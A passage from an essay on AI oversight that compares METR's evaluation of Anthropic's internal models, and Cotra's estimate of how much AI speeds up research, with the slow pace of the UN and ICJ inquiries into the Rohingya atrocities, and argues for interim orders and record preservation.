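Including unreleased models can considerably change the estimated rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer holds once the internal models that METR included are counted. An observer who relied on released models would have had a selected sample, as the mission did when it met only the Rohingya who had reached Bangladesh.

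Cotra takes the inference further and uses METR's headline figure to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. If AI improves only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the improvement, which gives four to nine times.
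3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of perhaps ten times today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times, which seems to confirm the estimate, although METR had criticised the company's earlier staff survey partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The calculation is also sensitive to the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. Cotra calls the result very uncertain and thinks a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. The result is a reasonable ground for asking Anthropic for its data, but not for accusing it of anything.

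### Slow inquiries and fast models

The mission published its main report 17 months after the Human Rights Council created it, and a year after the attacks of August 2017. The Court gave its judgment seven years after The Gambia's application. A developer that replaced its best model every four months would do so 21 times in those seven years.

Even METR's quick work was soon out of date. METR published its review of the July models almost four months after the date the review covers. The system card for Mythos 5.2 came out four days after METR's main assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a system card only six weeks earlier.

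Courts can order interim measures before they decide a case. The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence about ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case, roughly as long as METR spent at Anthropic. The judges did not have to decide first whether anyone had committed genocide. A body overseeing AI could similarly order a developer to delay a release or admit testers while it considered the evidence, and leave any finding about knowledge or intent until later.

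A later finding could still help hold a company responsible, and some AI evidence can survive a slow inquiry better than evidence of a massacre, because a developer can keep an exact copy of an old model while graves decay and memories fade. Auditors can test the copy years later, with methods that did not exist when the company released the model, to find out what it could do. To find out what the company knew, investigators would also need its test results and messages from the time, and someone would have to order the company to preserve these records before anyone had reason to delete them.
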